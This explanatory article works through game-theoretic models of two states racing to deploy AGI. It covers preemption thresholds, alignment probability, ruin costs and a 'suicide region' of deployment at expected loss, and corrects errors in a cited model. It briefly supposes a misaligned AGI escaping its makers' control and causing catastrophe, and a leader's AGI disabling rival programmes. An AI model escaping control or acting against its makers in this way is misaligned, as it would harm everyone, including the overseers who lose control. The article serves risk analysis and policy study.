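# Modelling a two-state race to deploy AGI as a continuous-time game

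## The question and the tools needed to model it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that can do any intellectual work a person can do. Governments, above all those of the United States and China, have reason to want to deploy it first, because the first state to do so might gain a lasting military and economic lead. An AGI is aligned if it pursues the aims its makers intended. A misaligned one could escape their control and cause a catastrophe that harms everyone, including the states that stayed out of the race. Economists and political scientists have begun to model this situation as a game, which in mathematics consists of a set of players, the moves open to each of them, and each player's payoff for every combination of moves.

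Two states can each deploy an AGI, which means irreversibly putting it into use. At every moment, each state either deploys or waits. Waiting gives safety researchers more time, so the AGI is more likely to be aligned when it is deployed, but it also lets the rival go first. Both states might prefer that both wait ten years, yet each would gain by deploying a day before the other.

A model of this race should give either a date of deployment or a condition that triggers it, such as "deploy once the prize is worth more than a certain amount". It should also give the probability of catastrophe at that moment, because a race that ends in two years with a 5% chance of catastrophe calls for a different policy from one that ends in two years with a 60% chance. Deriving both results requires a few ideas from economics and finance.

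### Games of timing

In a timing game, players choose only when to act. A simple example is "grab the dollar", in which a dollar lies on a table between two players and either may reach for it in each round. A player who grabs alone keeps the dollar, but if both grab at once, each pays a one-dollar fine. Suppose each player grabs with probability one half in every round. Grabbing then wins a dollar half the time and loses a dollar half the time, so its average payoff is zero. Waiting is also worth zero, since either the other player takes the dollar or the same game starts again. Neither player can do better by changing strategy, so competition to grab first leaves both with an expected gain of zero.

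Economists call this preemption, which means acting early so that the rival cannot act first. It arises when the leader, who moves first, earns more than the follower (L > F in the race's notation). When the follower earns more, the game becomes a war of attrition, in which each player waits, hoping the other will move first. Steg and Thijssen (2018) built an investment game in which preemption and attrition both occur along typical paths of play.

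Continuous time suits an AGI race better than rounds do, since a state can deploy at any instant and modellers can use calculus to find the best one. However, *On the Foundations of Dynamic Games and Probability* (2025) points out that the solution to the grab-the-dollar game is natural in rounds but hard to justify in continuous time, because a long pattern of action and reaction collapses into a single moment.

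### Putting a value on an uncertain future

The expected value of a gamble is the average of its outcomes, each weighted by its probability. For example, an invented project costs 60 today and, in five years, pays 100 with probability 0.8 and nothing otherwise. The expected value of the payment is 80, which looks like a gain of 20.

Money in five years is worth less than money now, so the expected payoff of 80 must be discounted. At a discount rate r, a payment t years away is worth exp(−rt) of its face value today. With r at 5% a year and t at five years, the factor is 0.78, so the expected 80 is worth about 62 today. Subtracting the cost of 60 leaves a net present value of roughly 2, so the project is still just worth doing. If the bad outcome costs 30 instead of nothing, the net present value falls to about −2. A modest chance of loss is enough to reverse the decision, and the possible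 loss in an AGI race is large.

Some dangers arise all at once, as when a state switches on a system that is either aligned or not. Others build up for as long as people develop or run a risky technology. The hazard rate h describes the second kind. It is the chance per unit of time that disaster strikes, given that it has not struck already. At a constant hazard of 10% a year, the chance of surviving five years is exp(−0.1 × 5), or 61%. This is higher than the 50% found by subtracting 10 percentage points for each year, because each year's hazard applies only if the earlier years passed safely. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) gives the example of a 1% monthly hazard, which implies about an 11% chance of catastrophe over a year. If the hazard varies, the chance of survival is exp(−H), where H is the hazard added up over time.

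Survival and discounting have the same mathematical form, so a constant hazard has the same effect as adding to the discount rate. At a 5% discount rate, an income of 1 a year forever is worth 1/0.05 = 20. With a 10% yearly hazard of losing it for good, it is worth 1/0.15, or about 6.7. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) value their players' earnings this way in *Racing to Ruin*.

### The value of waiting, and a prize that moves at random

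Net present value compares acting now with never acting, but acting later may be better than either. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an irreversible investment costs 100 and will be worth either 150 or 70 next year, with equal odds. Investing today yields 110 − 100 = 10 on average. Waiting a year and investing only if the value is 150 yields 50 half the time, which averages 25, or about 24 after discounting at 5%. The difference of 14 is the option value of waiting, which comes from being able to decline the investment if it turns out to be worth only 70.

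If a rival may take the whole opportunity during that year, waiting is worth 24 multiplied by the chance that the opportunity is still there. Once the chance of preemption passes about 58%, investing blind is the better choice. Tan (2026) starts from this tension in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. Standard investment theory recommends delay when mistakes are costly and irreversible, but a large prize for the winner reduces the value of delay. If the rival's mistake would ruin both sides, waiting is even less attractive, because the state that waits is harmed too.

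News about the prize rarely comes in one piece a year from now. To let it arrive continuously, finance uses a random growth path known as geometric Brownian motion:

dV = μV dt + σV dZ

Here V is the value of the prize, μ its average growth rate and σ its volatility, while dZ is a small random shock that averages zero. Growth and shocks are both proportional to V, so V changes in percentage terms and never falls below zero. With V at 100 today, μ at 5% and σ at 30% a year, the average value after a year is 105, and V has about a two-thirds chance of ending between 74 and 136. A rule such as "deploy when V first reaches 120" sets the condition in advance, but the deployment date depends on the random shocks. The model therefore gives a range of possible dates, and in some cases V may never reach the threshold.

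### Two meanings of "risk-neutral"

Tan's set-up uses "risk-neutral" in two different senses, one for the agents and one for the "risk-neutral world" in which the prize follows its random path.

A risk-neutral player cares only about expected value, so they are indifferent between a certain 50 and a coin toss that pays 100 or nothing. Risk neutrality is an assumption about tastes, and it makes payoffs easy to handle because they can be averaged.

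The risk-neutral world, which Tan writes as Q, is a device for pricing options. Suppose a share costs 100 today and will be worth either 130 or 80 next year, and the interest rate is 5%. An option to buy the share next year for 100 will pay 30 if the share rises and nothing if it falls. An investor can copy those payments exactly by buying 0.6 of a share and borrowing 45.7, at a net cost of 14.3, so the option must also cost 14.3. A quicker way to get the same price is to pretend that the share rises with probability one half, which makes its average return equal to the interest rate, and to discount the option's average payment of 15. The price does not depend on the true probability of a rise, which might be 70%, or on anyone's attitude to risk.

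The shortcut is valid because investors can buy and sell the share. No traded asset tracks V, the value of AGI to a state, so the pricing argument does not apply to it. Shares in AI companies follow company profits rather than a lasting strategic lead, and an exchange destroyed in a catastrophe could not settle trades.

The difference affects the growth rate. In a risk-neutral world the prize must grow at r − δ, the interest rate minus whatever the asset pays its owner. Tan sets μ equal to r − δ and also describes it as the expected growth rate of AI capabilities. The two rates are equal only if investors demand no extra return for bearing the risk in V. Tan's conditions for deployment do not contain μ, so they are unaffected, but anyone calculating a deployment date will need to choose between the two meanings. It is safer to keep the players' linear preferences and drop Q, so that μ is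 the growth rate the states actually expect and r is their discount rate.

### What counts as a solution

Each state's best date depends on the other's, so neither can solve its problem alone. The usual solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of plans from which no player gains by departing while the others keep to theirs. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) is an early formal model of an AI race that shows how to find one. In it, several teams each have a capability drawn at random between zero and a maximum, and each picks a safety level between zero and one. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds its AI first, and its safety level is the probability that no disaster follows. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If the race ends safely, each loser gets 1 minus its "enmity" towards the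 winner. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) explains that at an enmity of 0.4, a rival's victory is 40% as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team that lowers its safety level slightly is more likely to win, which matters more to it the greater its enmity, but it is also more likely to cause a disaster if it wins. The two effects balance when the safety level equals the maximum capability divided by the product of enmity and the number of teams (or at full safety, if that ratio exceeds one). With two teams, and with enmity and maximum capability both at 1, the safety level is one half and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the chance is 80%. If the two teams can see each other's capabilities, their chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%, because a leader with a close rival cuts safety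 to stay ahead.

These teams choose once and simultaneously, so the model estimates the risk but not when it arises, and no team can respond to what another has done. When players move over time, Nash equilibrium is too permissive because it can rest on threats that nobody would carry out. Suppose state A can wait, which gives each side 2, or deploy. If A deploys, state B can accept the result, which gives A 3 and B 1, or retaliate, which gives each −5. In one Nash equilibrium, A waits because B would retaliate. But if A did deploy, B would accept, since 1 is better than −5. A subgame-perfect equilibrium excludes such threats by requiring that no player could gain by changing their plan after any history, including histories that do not occur in the equilibrium. In a game with a last move, backward induction finds this equilibrium by solving the final decision first and working back to the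 start. In this example, B would accept, so A deploys and gets 3 instead of 2.

In many subgame-perfect equilibria, each side holds back only as long as the other has never deviated. A Markov perfect equilibrium is a subgame-perfect equilibrium in which each player's strategy depends only on the current state of the race. A Markov strategy can be "deploy when V reaches 120" but not "wait unless the rival once broke a promise". In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), the state consists of each player's capability and the level that safety work has reached. Restricting players to Markov strategies makes a model much easier to solve, but it rules out restraint that depends on punishing past conduct, unless that conduct is reflected in the current state.

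### Where the models come from

In the 1980s, economists used the mathematics of such races to study patents and new machinery. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, found conditions under which a firm with an arbitrarily small head start shuts out its rivals. Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, showed that the threat of preemption leaves two competing firms with equal gains. Around 2000, economists combined these games with the theory of option value. The combined models do not always predict a rush; in *Preemption and Rent Dissipation with Multiple Investments*, enough volatility leads both firms to invest together at the socially best date. Armstrong and colleagues then applied a static race model to teams developing AI, and later work modelled states instead. Stafford,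 Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* models when a state deploys a technology before learning how to limit its dangers. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, find that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead does more to secure victory. Continuous-time models of the AGI race soon followed: Tan's in December 2025, revised in May 2026; two by Fudenberg and Koh in July and September 2026; and, in November, Gan's model of rival countries and its companion on rival companies, Gan (2026), *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. These models disagree about whether danger delays deployment. In Tan's model a worse shared catastrophe does nothing to delay it, whereas in both of Fudenberg and Koh's a high enough risk can make rivals hold back without any outside authority.

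## Writing down the race and its payoffs

Tan builds the race from two states, a prize whose value changes over time, a probability that the AGI is aligned, and one irreversible move. Another modeller could reasonably change almost any of these, and some of those changes lead to different advice.

The two states are identical. Either can deploy at any moment, at the same cost, with the same chance of getting an aligned AGI and the same loss if it is misaligned. Neither has a technical lead, so they differ only in who moves first. This symmetry shortens the algebra because a result for one state holds for the other. Tan argues that two players fairly represent the United States and China, and that adding players would not change the main result as long as a disaster harms all of them. Treating each state as a single decision-maker is a larger simplification, since companies build the systems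 and have their own aims. Gan's model instead treats rival companies as the players.

The prize V follows geometric Brownian motion, a random growth path. It tends to grow because AI becomes more capable, so an AGI deployed later is usually worth more. Neither state can change how fast V grows. A modeller who thinks the states control the pace would make growth depend on their effort, and one who expects sudden breakthroughs would add jumps to the path. Tan points out that a state can compare leading with following at any given V without knowing how V reached that value. A different path would therefore change the date of deployment but not the payoffs at a given V.

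The alignment probability rises with time:

q(t) = 1 − exp(−kt)

Here t is the number of years of safety research before deployment and k is the safety-learning rate. With k at 0.1, q is about 10% after one year, 39% after five, 63% after ten and 86% after twenty. Each year removes the same fraction of the remaining danger, so each year adds less to q than the one before, and q never reaches one.

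The formula makes misalignment certain at t = 0, so anyone applying it must decide when the clock started. If researchers had already done ten years of useful work when the race began, then with k at 0.1 the chance of alignment would start at 63%. The formula also leaves V out of q, so an AGI worth ten times as much is no harder to align. Gan instead assumes that a stronger system is more likely to have aims its makers didn't intend, and is harder to contain. If that is right, q should fall as V rises, and waiting might increase the prize without making deployment safer.

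### The payoffs of leading and following

The game ends when one state deploys. That state is the leader, and its payoff is

L = (1 − S)qV − (1 − q)D − I

With probability q the AGI is aligned and the leader keeps its share of the prize, 1 − S. With probability 1 − q the AGI is misaligned and the leader suffers the ruin cost D. The leader pays the deployment cost I in both cases. The other state, the follower, receives

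F = SqV − (1 − q)D

The follower gets the fraction S of the prize if the AGI is aligned, and suffers the same disaster loss D as the leader if it is misaligned. The follower avoids the deployment cost I because it never deploys.

Both payoffs are measured relative to a world in which nobody has deployed, which has a value of zero. They are valued at the moment of deployment, so L and F can be compared on the same date without a discount rate, but comparing deployment today with deployment in five years requires one. The two equations do not cover simultaneous deployment, so a full solution needs a rule for it.

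Subtracting F from L gives the advantage of going first:

L − F = (1 − 2S)qV − I

The ruin cost cancels because it is the same in both payoffs, which Tan calls the cancellation effect. The leader's payoff minus the follower's is therefore the leader's share of the prize minus the follower's share, multiplied by the chance that there is a prize, less the cost of deploying. If the states would split the prize equally, S is one half and the leader's payoff is lower than the follower's by the cost of deploying. If S is above one half, each state would rather go second, and the race becomes a war of attrition.

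### Two worked examples

Two sets of invented numbers illustrate the payoffs. In both, the unit is the cost of deployment, so I = 1. Both also have D = 100, which means that each state loses a hundred times the cost of deployment if the AGI is misaligned, and S = 0, which means that the winner takes everything.

The snapshot describes a single moment, with q = 0.5 and V = 30. In the dated example, which follows the race through time, V starts at 10 and grows at 10% a year without random shocks, so V = 10 exp(0.1t). With k = 0.1, q = 1 − exp(−0.1t).

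| Example | V | q | Expected ruin cost, (1 − q)D | L | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshot | 30 | 0.50 | 50 | −36 | −50 |
| Dated, year 0 | 10 | 0 | 100 | −101 | −100 |
| Dated, year 10 | 27.2 | 0.63 | 36.8 | −20.6 | −36.8 |
| Dated, year 20 | 73.9 | 0.86 | 13.5 | 49.4 | −13.5 |

In the snapshot, the leader expects to win 15, lose 50 to disaster and lose a further 1, for a total of −36. The follower expects −50. Leading is therefore better than following by 14, but much worse than the zero that both would get if neither deployed. A state waits if it is sure its rival will hold back, because zero is better than −36, and goes first if it is sure its rival is about to deploy, because −36 is better than −50.

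In the dated example, following is slightly better than leading at the start, because an AGI deployed then is certain to fail and the failure harms the leader more. By year 10, leading is better than following, though both states expect a loss. By year 20, the leader expects a gain, though the follower still expects a loss.

### When the danger arises and what reduces it

In Tan's model, a single random draw at deployment determines whether there is a disaster. A state could therefore keep a finished AGI on its servers for twenty years and run no risk in the meantime.

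In Gan's model, the danger instead builds up during development. Using a capable system adds danger every month, and training stronger systems, whose properties are not yet known, adds danger with each increase in capability. A pause removes the danger from training but not from use, although safety research during the pause reduces both for later. In Gan's illustrative baseline, development at full speed takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, with three-quarters of the accumulated hazard falling in the last three months. The model includes no danger after the most advanced system is complete, whereas Tan's includes none before deployment.

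A single draw suits a system that its makers keep isolated until they hand it real power. A hazard is more suitable if developers rely on each system to build the next, since a misaligned one could then do harm long before any formal deployment. The choice affects what a cautious state should do. Waiting always raises the chance of a good outcome in Tan's model, but it may not in Gan's. If all the danger came from use, at a constant rate before safety research reduced it, slower development would just add months of exposure. In an extension of Fudenberg and Koh's hazard-based model, the danger persists even after every firm has stopped advancing.

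The two kinds of danger can also coexist. The chance of surviving development and then deploying an aligned AGI is the survival probability exp(−H) times q. If the survival probability is 61%, as in the earlier example, and q is 0.5, this chance is about 30%.

Tan also assumes that safety improves with time alone, so the states don't need to fund it and can't speed it up. This is a reasonable first approximation if researchers learn mostly by watching weaker systems at work. But safety research takes people and computing power, and a state that waits without funding any may learn little. In Gan's baseline, half of the learning needs no dedicated computing power, and the other half grows with the square root of the share of computing power devoted to safety. Quadrupling that share doubles the second half, so learning runs 1.5 times as fast overall. In the dated example, the same speed-up would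 raise k from 0.1 to 0.15, and q would reach one half in 4.6 years instead of 6.9.

Tan proposes a similar extension, in which spending on safety raises a state's k, with diminishing returns. The two states can then differ. The one that spends more has a better chance of deploying an aligned AGI, so it has a reason to fear its rival going first that it would not have if both were equally careful.

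### A follower who can still deploy

The follower in Tan's model has no further move. This makes sense if an aligned AGI would let the leader shut down every competing programme within days, through cyberattacks or by some means nobody has thought of. It makes less sense if the leader gains only a head start. The American lead in nuclear weapons did not prevent the Soviet Union from testing its first one in 1949, four years after the United States. In Fudenberg and Tirole's technology-adoption game, too, a firm can still adopt after its rival has.

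Letting the follower deploy would change both payoffs. The follower would gain an option that had value if the first AGI were aligned. The leader would lose its monopoly and face a second chance of disaster, from its rival's system. Suppose each deployment has an alignment probability of one half, independently of the other. The chance that both systems are aligned is then 25%, so a calculation that stops at the first deployment understates the danger by putting the chance of safety at 50%. On the other hand, the follower would have less reason to rush if it knew it could still deploy after coming second.

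### What the second state loses

According to Tan, a rival with an aligned AGI would dominate the follower in every domain, and the follower would lose its sovereignty. The equation for F omits this loss. With S = 0 and an aligned AGI, the follower receives zero, the same as if nobody deploys, so in the model living under a rival's permanent dominance is no worse than carrying on as before. The modelled states race only because they want the prize, whereas Tan's account of why states race rests largely on their fear of losing.

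The word "aligned" hides the problem. It means aligned with the makers, so an AGI that is safe for the leader may be a weapon from the follower's point of view. To bring the payoff into line with the description, let B be the loss a state suffers when its rival deploys an aligned AGI. The follower's payoff becomes

F = SqV − qB − (1 − q)D

The loss is multiplied by q because a misaligned AGI harms both states and leaves no victor to subjugate anyone. With S = 0, the payoff from leading now exceeds the payoff from following by q(V + B) − I. The preemption threshold, the prize at which the two payoffs are equal, therefore falls from I/q to I/q − B.

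In the snapshot, I/q is 2, so a subjugation loss B of 1, no more than the cost of deployment, halves the threshold, and a loss of 2 brings it to zero. If B is larger still, a state that expects its rival to deploy would deploy an AGI worth nothing to it just to stop the rival from deploying first. Fear of subjugation also intensifies the race without making victory more valuable. If B is 30, which makes the loss from defeat as large as the gain from victory, the follower's payoff in the snapshot falls from −50 to −65 while the leader's stays at −36, so the advantage of leading rises from 14 to 29.

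Enmity in the model of Armstrong and colleagues measures the same fear on another scale. If we leave out the cost of deployment and set S = 0, its equivalent here is (V + B)/(V + D), the drop from victory to defeat divided by the drop from victory to disaster. In the snapshot, enmity is 0.23 without a subjugation loss and 0.46 if B is 30. It reaches one when B equals D, meaning that the government considers rule by its rival as bad as its country's destruction. A government that followed would then lose 100 in the snapshot whether the AGI was aligned or not.

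B could also be negative, because a rival's AGI might cure diseases and lower prices everywhere while leaving other countries to govern themselves. S could include some of that benefit, but S is subtracted from the leader's prize, and one country can get cheaper medicine without leaving less for another.

### What the prize is worth and what deployment costs

No market sets a price for V, so any estimate depends on assumptions about what an AGI would do. Suppose it permanently raised US output, now about $30 trillion a year, by 10%. The gain would be $3 trillion a year, which at a 5% discount rate is worth $60 trillion. This counts only economic gains and leaves out military advantage, which might matter more to a government. The 10% could also easily be too low for a technology that can do any intellectual work.

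Only the costs that a state incurs by deploying should count towards I. Money already spent on training should not affect the decision, because it is gone either way. Tan notes that training a frontier model often costs more than $100 million. Even if all of that counted, a $60 trillion prize would be 600,000 times as large, compared with 30 times in the snapshot. Deployment across a whole economy would need data centres and power stations costing far more, but I is probably still small relative to V. If so, it does little to hold a state back, and with S = 0 and no subjugation loss, nothing else can make leading worse than following.

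### What a capability gap reveals about the follower's share

Comparisons of American and Chinese AI often express the gap between them in months. How that gap affects S, which measures how much of the prize the follower ends up with, depends on what the leader can do with its head start.

Take the case in which the leader cannot stop its rival from catching up. The prize is a steady stream of benefits, the leader enjoys all of it for g years, and the two states then share it equally. The follower's share of the total value is S = ½ exp(−rg). With a discount rate of 5% and an invented gap of six months, S is 0.49. In the snapshot this turns the leader's advantage of 14 into a disadvantage of about 0.6, because a six-month monopoly is worth less than the cost of deploying. With a gap of ten years S is still 0.30, and the advantage of leading is about 5. (This ignores the second chance of disaster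 when the follower deploys.)

If the leader could use the same six months to disable its rival's programme permanently, S would be zero. A short measured gap is therefore compatible with almost any value of S up to one half. Tan's assumption that S is close to zero is a claim about what an AGI could do to a rival in a short time, and benchmark scores for current models offer little evidence about that.

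### How bad a disaster would be

Experts use the word "catastrophe" for losses of very different sizes. The survey of 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses as examples. The experts put the chance of a catastrophe in this sense within five years at 10% or more for 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk if current trends continue. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers a far larger event, in which AI directly causes the deaths of more than a tenth of the world's population, and human extinction would be a larger loss still.

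A $100 billion loss is about a third of one percent of annual US output. Economists can put a price on extinction by starting from the value of a statistical life. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. US regulators use figures roughly this large or somewhat higher. Multiplying $10 million by 340 million Americans gives $3,400 trillion, which is more than a century of national output and 34,000 times the $100 billion threshold.

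This makes D about 57 times V, the $60 trillion prize. In the snapshot D is only 3.3 times V, so the example describes a severe disaster that the country survives, unless AGI is worth far more than estimated above. Tan gives the collapse of critical infrastructure and large-scale economic disruption as examples of survivable disasters with a finite D.

The $3,400 trillion figure has two weaknesses. It counts only people alive today, not those who would have been born later. It also takes what people pay to avoid tiny risks and applies it to enormous ones. Someone who accepts $1,000 to run a 1-in-10,000 risk of death would not accept $5 million to run a risk of one half. The method therefore works best when q is close to one and worst in a case like the snapshot.

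### How likely an AGI is to be aligned

Nobody has deployed an AGI, so we cannot calculate q from past successes and failures. The main evidence is what researchers believe. AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed authors at leading machine-learning venues since 2016. In its latest round, carried out in December 2024 and published in September 2026, it asked for the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. The median answer was 10% and the mean 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10% and 26% at least 25%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for the corresponding 2023 answers.

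Only a tenth of the invited researchers replied in the latest round, and Portfolio adds that the sample probably contains too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at those venues. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in an earlier round because he thought many questions assumed the viewpoint of people already worried about extinction, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. A smaller survey of 50 Nordic researchers and experts by the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet found no consensus. Three mathematics professors put the risk by 2050 at 60–80%, others call it low, and some think too little is known to give a number, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*.

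Even a perfect survey of this kind would not measure 1 − q, because the question covers every route to catastrophe, including deliberate misuse, and does not assume that anyone deploys an AGI. Suppose a researcher gives a 10% chance of catastrophe, thinks there is an even chance that anyone will deploy an AGI, and believes that a misaligned AGI is the only danger. Their 1 − q is then 20%. Each answer also averages over careful and hurried deployments, while q in the model applies to deployment on a particular date. Most researchers would probably consider the snapshot's q of one half pessimistic for a deployment at an average moment, but it is more plausible for one brought forward by a race. Gan's range for the chance of catastrophe from development at full speed is 25% to 75%.

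### How fast waiting improves safety

The safety-learning rate k is the least well-supported number in the model, because estimating it requires knowing how q changes from year to year, and even the present level of q is a matter of opinion. The survey answers give a rough estimate. Respondents in the latest AI Impacts round put even odds on machines outperforming people at every task by 2042, 18 years after the survey. If the clock started in 2024 and the chance of misalignment will have fallen to the median answer of 10% by 2042, k is 0.13 a year. Using the mean of 18.3% gives 0.09. The 0.1 in the dated example lies between the two. But respondents to the same survey gave 2098 as the date when every occupation could be automated, which reduces k to 0.03 with the median risk. These estimates also treat the survey probabilities as values of 1 − q, which is questionable for the reasons already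 given.

Gan's calibration implies much faster learning. In his baseline, safety knowledge grows by 0.086 units a month, so a year of research cuts the hazard at every later level of capability by 64%. If k were equally high, at about 1.03 a year, q would reach one half after eight months instead of seven years. The comparison is loose, since his rate reduces a hazard and k reduces a one-off probability. Gan chose the 0.086 so that a regime of outside risk assessments and government limits would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. Both percentages are judgements taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development.

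Measuring k would require comparing systems of equal capability after different amounts of safety work and recording how often each behaved as its makers intended. Even then, researchers would have to assume that the trend continued up to AGI. Until they have such data, a tenfold range for k is not excessive, and that uncertainty carries over to any deployment date that depends on k.

### Risk neutrality when the loss is extinction

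To a risk-neutral state, an even chance of losing 100 is no worse than a one-in-a-million chance of losing 50 million, because the expected loss is 50 in both cases. Risk neutrality describes a large government fairly well when the country can recover from the losses, because the government takes many gambles and the good results can offset the bad. After extinction, there are no later gambles to offset the loss. The expected loss in the snapshot is 50, but a state would actually lose either 100 or nothing.

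The equations work only if D is finite. Tan at one point calls the cost of global ruin infinite, but L and F would then both be minus infinity whenever q is below one, so the difference between them would be undefined and the ruin cost would not cancel. An infinite D would also mean that a planner acting for both states should never deploy, because q approaches one without reaching it, and that any reduction in risk, however small, would justify any sacrifice.

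A modeller can avoid this by capping D at the value of everything the state and its people have to lose, which is very large but finite. All the equations above then hold. The alternative is to rank the outcomes on a bounded scale instead of counting in money, as Armstrong and colleagues do with their zero-to-one scoring. Such a scale can also reflect that a prize twice as large is rarely twice as good. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones weighs the growth that AI could bring against a chance of extinction, and finds that the risk worth taking depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value to people who are already well off. A risk-neutral state values each extra unit of the prize equally, so for any finite D it will gamble if V is large enough.

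## Solving for the date of deployment

Whether a state gains by deploying depends on what would happen if it didn't. If it expects its rival to deploy, it compares leading with following; if it expects its rival to hold back, it compares leading with a world in which nobody has deployed, which is worth zero. Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, solved both comparisons for the prize V. The 2026 revision added a third, in which a planner acting for both states compares the sum of their payoffs with zero. Each solution is the threshold value of V at which the two sides of the comparison are equal.

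### The three thresholds

The preemption threshold comes from setting L equal to F:

(1 − S)qV − (1 − q)D − I = SqV − (1 − q)D

(1 − S)qV − I = SqV

(1 − 2S)qV = I

V = I/((1 − 2S)q)

The expected ruin cost, (1 − q)D, appears on both sides of the first line, so it cancels in the second. In the snapshot, where I = 1, S = 0 and q = 0.5, the threshold is 2. If S is one half or more, the equation has no positive solution, because no prize is large enough to make leading the better position.

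Below this threshold, each state would rather follow, so neither deploys. Above it, each would rather lead, so a state that expects its rival to deploy next month gains by deploying this month. The rival can reason the same way, so the date moves earlier until going first is no longer an advantage, at L = F. This argument assumes that one of the two will deploy, which has to be checked separately.

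For the break-even threshold, the leader's payoff is set against zero:

(1 − S)qV − (1 − q)D − I = 0

(1 − S)qV = I + (1 − q)D

V = (I + (1 − q)D)/((1 − S)q)

The leader's ruin cost appears only on the left-hand side of the first line, so it does not cancel and the answer depends on D. With D = 100, the snapshot's break-even threshold is 51/0.5 = 102.

The planner adds L and F. The two shares of the prize sum to one, so S disappears, and the ruin cost counts once for each state:

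qV − 2(1 − q)D − I = 0

V = (I + 2(1 − q)D)/q

In the snapshot, this is 101/0.5 = 202. The snapshot's prize is 30, fifteen times the preemption threshold but less than a third of the break-even threshold.

### Racing at an expected loss

Tan calls the prizes between the preemption and break-even thresholds the suicide region. In the snapshot, the region runs from 2 to 102. It includes the prize of 30, so a state facing that prize deploys first, at an expected loss, if it thinks its rival is about to deploy. Raising D to 1,000 moves the upper end to 1,002 and leaves the lower end at 2. Tan concludes that the size of a shared catastrophe does not deter deployment, and that a worse catastrophe widens the range of prizes for which states race at a loss.

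Tan's third claim is that the race leads to deployment too early for the two states taken together, because the preemption threshold is below the planner's. Even a state that deployed only when it expected a gain would move too soon, because it would ignore the loss it imposed on its rival. Tan mentions that Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have each put the chance of catastrophic failure at about 20%. With q set to 0.8 to match and the snapshot's other numbers unchanged, the break-even threshold is 26 and the planner's is 51. A prize of 30 would then be outside the suicide region. The leader would expect to gain 3 and the follower to lose 20, for a combined expected loss of 17.

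Tan's diagram places the present race between the United States and China inside the suicide region, but Tan drew that point as an illustration and did not calculate it. As the last example shows, a different q could easily move the point.

### Two slips in the algebra

Our own check of the derivations found two errors, neither of which overturns Tan's conclusions. The first concerns when the suicide region exists. For S below one half, the preemption threshold is lower than the break-even threshold if

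(1 − S)I < (1 − 2S)(I + (1 − q)D)

SI < (1 − 2S)(1 − q)D

D > IS/((1 − 2S)(1 − q))

When the winner takes everything, the right-hand side is zero, so any positive ruin cost creates a suicide region. With S = 0.4 and q = 0.5, D has to exceed 4.

Tan's Proposition 2 gives a different condition, that D must exceed ((1 − 2S)qV − I)/(1 − q). This contains V, although the existence of a range of prizes cannot depend on the current prize. In the snapshot, the condition requires D to be above 28. But if D were 10, the region would still exist, running from 2 to 12, and the prize of 30 would be above it. With S = 0, Tan's condition tests whether the current prize is below break-even, which is a useful but different test. With a positive S, it tests this only if 1 − S replaces 1 − 2S.

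The corrected condition also determines when deployment at the preemption threshold is premature. If the payoffs from leading and following are both zero at some prize, their sum is also zero, so all three thresholds coincide. When D exceeds IS/((1 − 2S)(1 − q)), the preemption threshold is the lowest of the three and the planner's is the highest. Tan proves this ordering only for S = 0.

The second error is in Proposition 3, on the widening of the region. For each unit added to D, the break-even threshold minus the preemption threshold grows by (1 − q)/((1 − S)q), which is exactly 1 in the snapshot. The derivative in the proposition has the wrong sign for the difference as the proposition writes it, but the region does widen.

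### Why a worse disaster does not deter, and what might

D cancels out only when a state compares its own deployment with its rival's, and it matters a great deal when the alternative is that nobody deploys.

A similar result holds in an extension of Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, in which each firm advances until it decides to stop for good, and the danger persists after it stops. A firm bears the existing hazard whether or not it stops, so even a severe hazard cannot end the race if it isn't growing.

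Tan applies the cancellation to "warning shots", disasters bad enough to frighten governments but small enough to survive, such as a trading system setting off a worldwide financial crash or a grid-management system cutting power to hospitals. Tan argues that a warning shot would raise the states' estimates of D without affecting the preemption threshold. It would therefore bring about the cooperation many people expect only if it also led governments to change the payoffs, through measures such as liability or prize-sharing.

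That argument is incomplete, because a warning shot would also be evidence about alignment. A government that watched an AI system crash the markets would probably lower its estimate of q, and q does not cancel. If the estimate in the snapshot fell from 0.5 to 0.25, the preemption threshold would double from 2 to 4. The prize of 30 is still far above that, so Tan's pessimistic conclusion holds in this example, but only because the prize is so large compared with the cost of deployment.

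### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

During the Cold War, each superpower feared that starting a nuclear war would lead to its own destruction, and the size of the disaster helped to prevent it. Tan asks why the same logic would not protect the world from an AGI race, and answers with a small change to the model. Let q now be the probability that a first strike destroys the enemy's arsenal, and let D be the cost of retaliation if it does not. A state that waits survives, so waiting is worth about zero. The threshold for striking is then

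V = (I + (1 − q)D)/q

This rises as D increases and as the probability q of a successful first strike falls. With D = 100 and q = 0.5, it is 102. If submarines and hardened silos reduce q to 0.01, it rises to 10,000.

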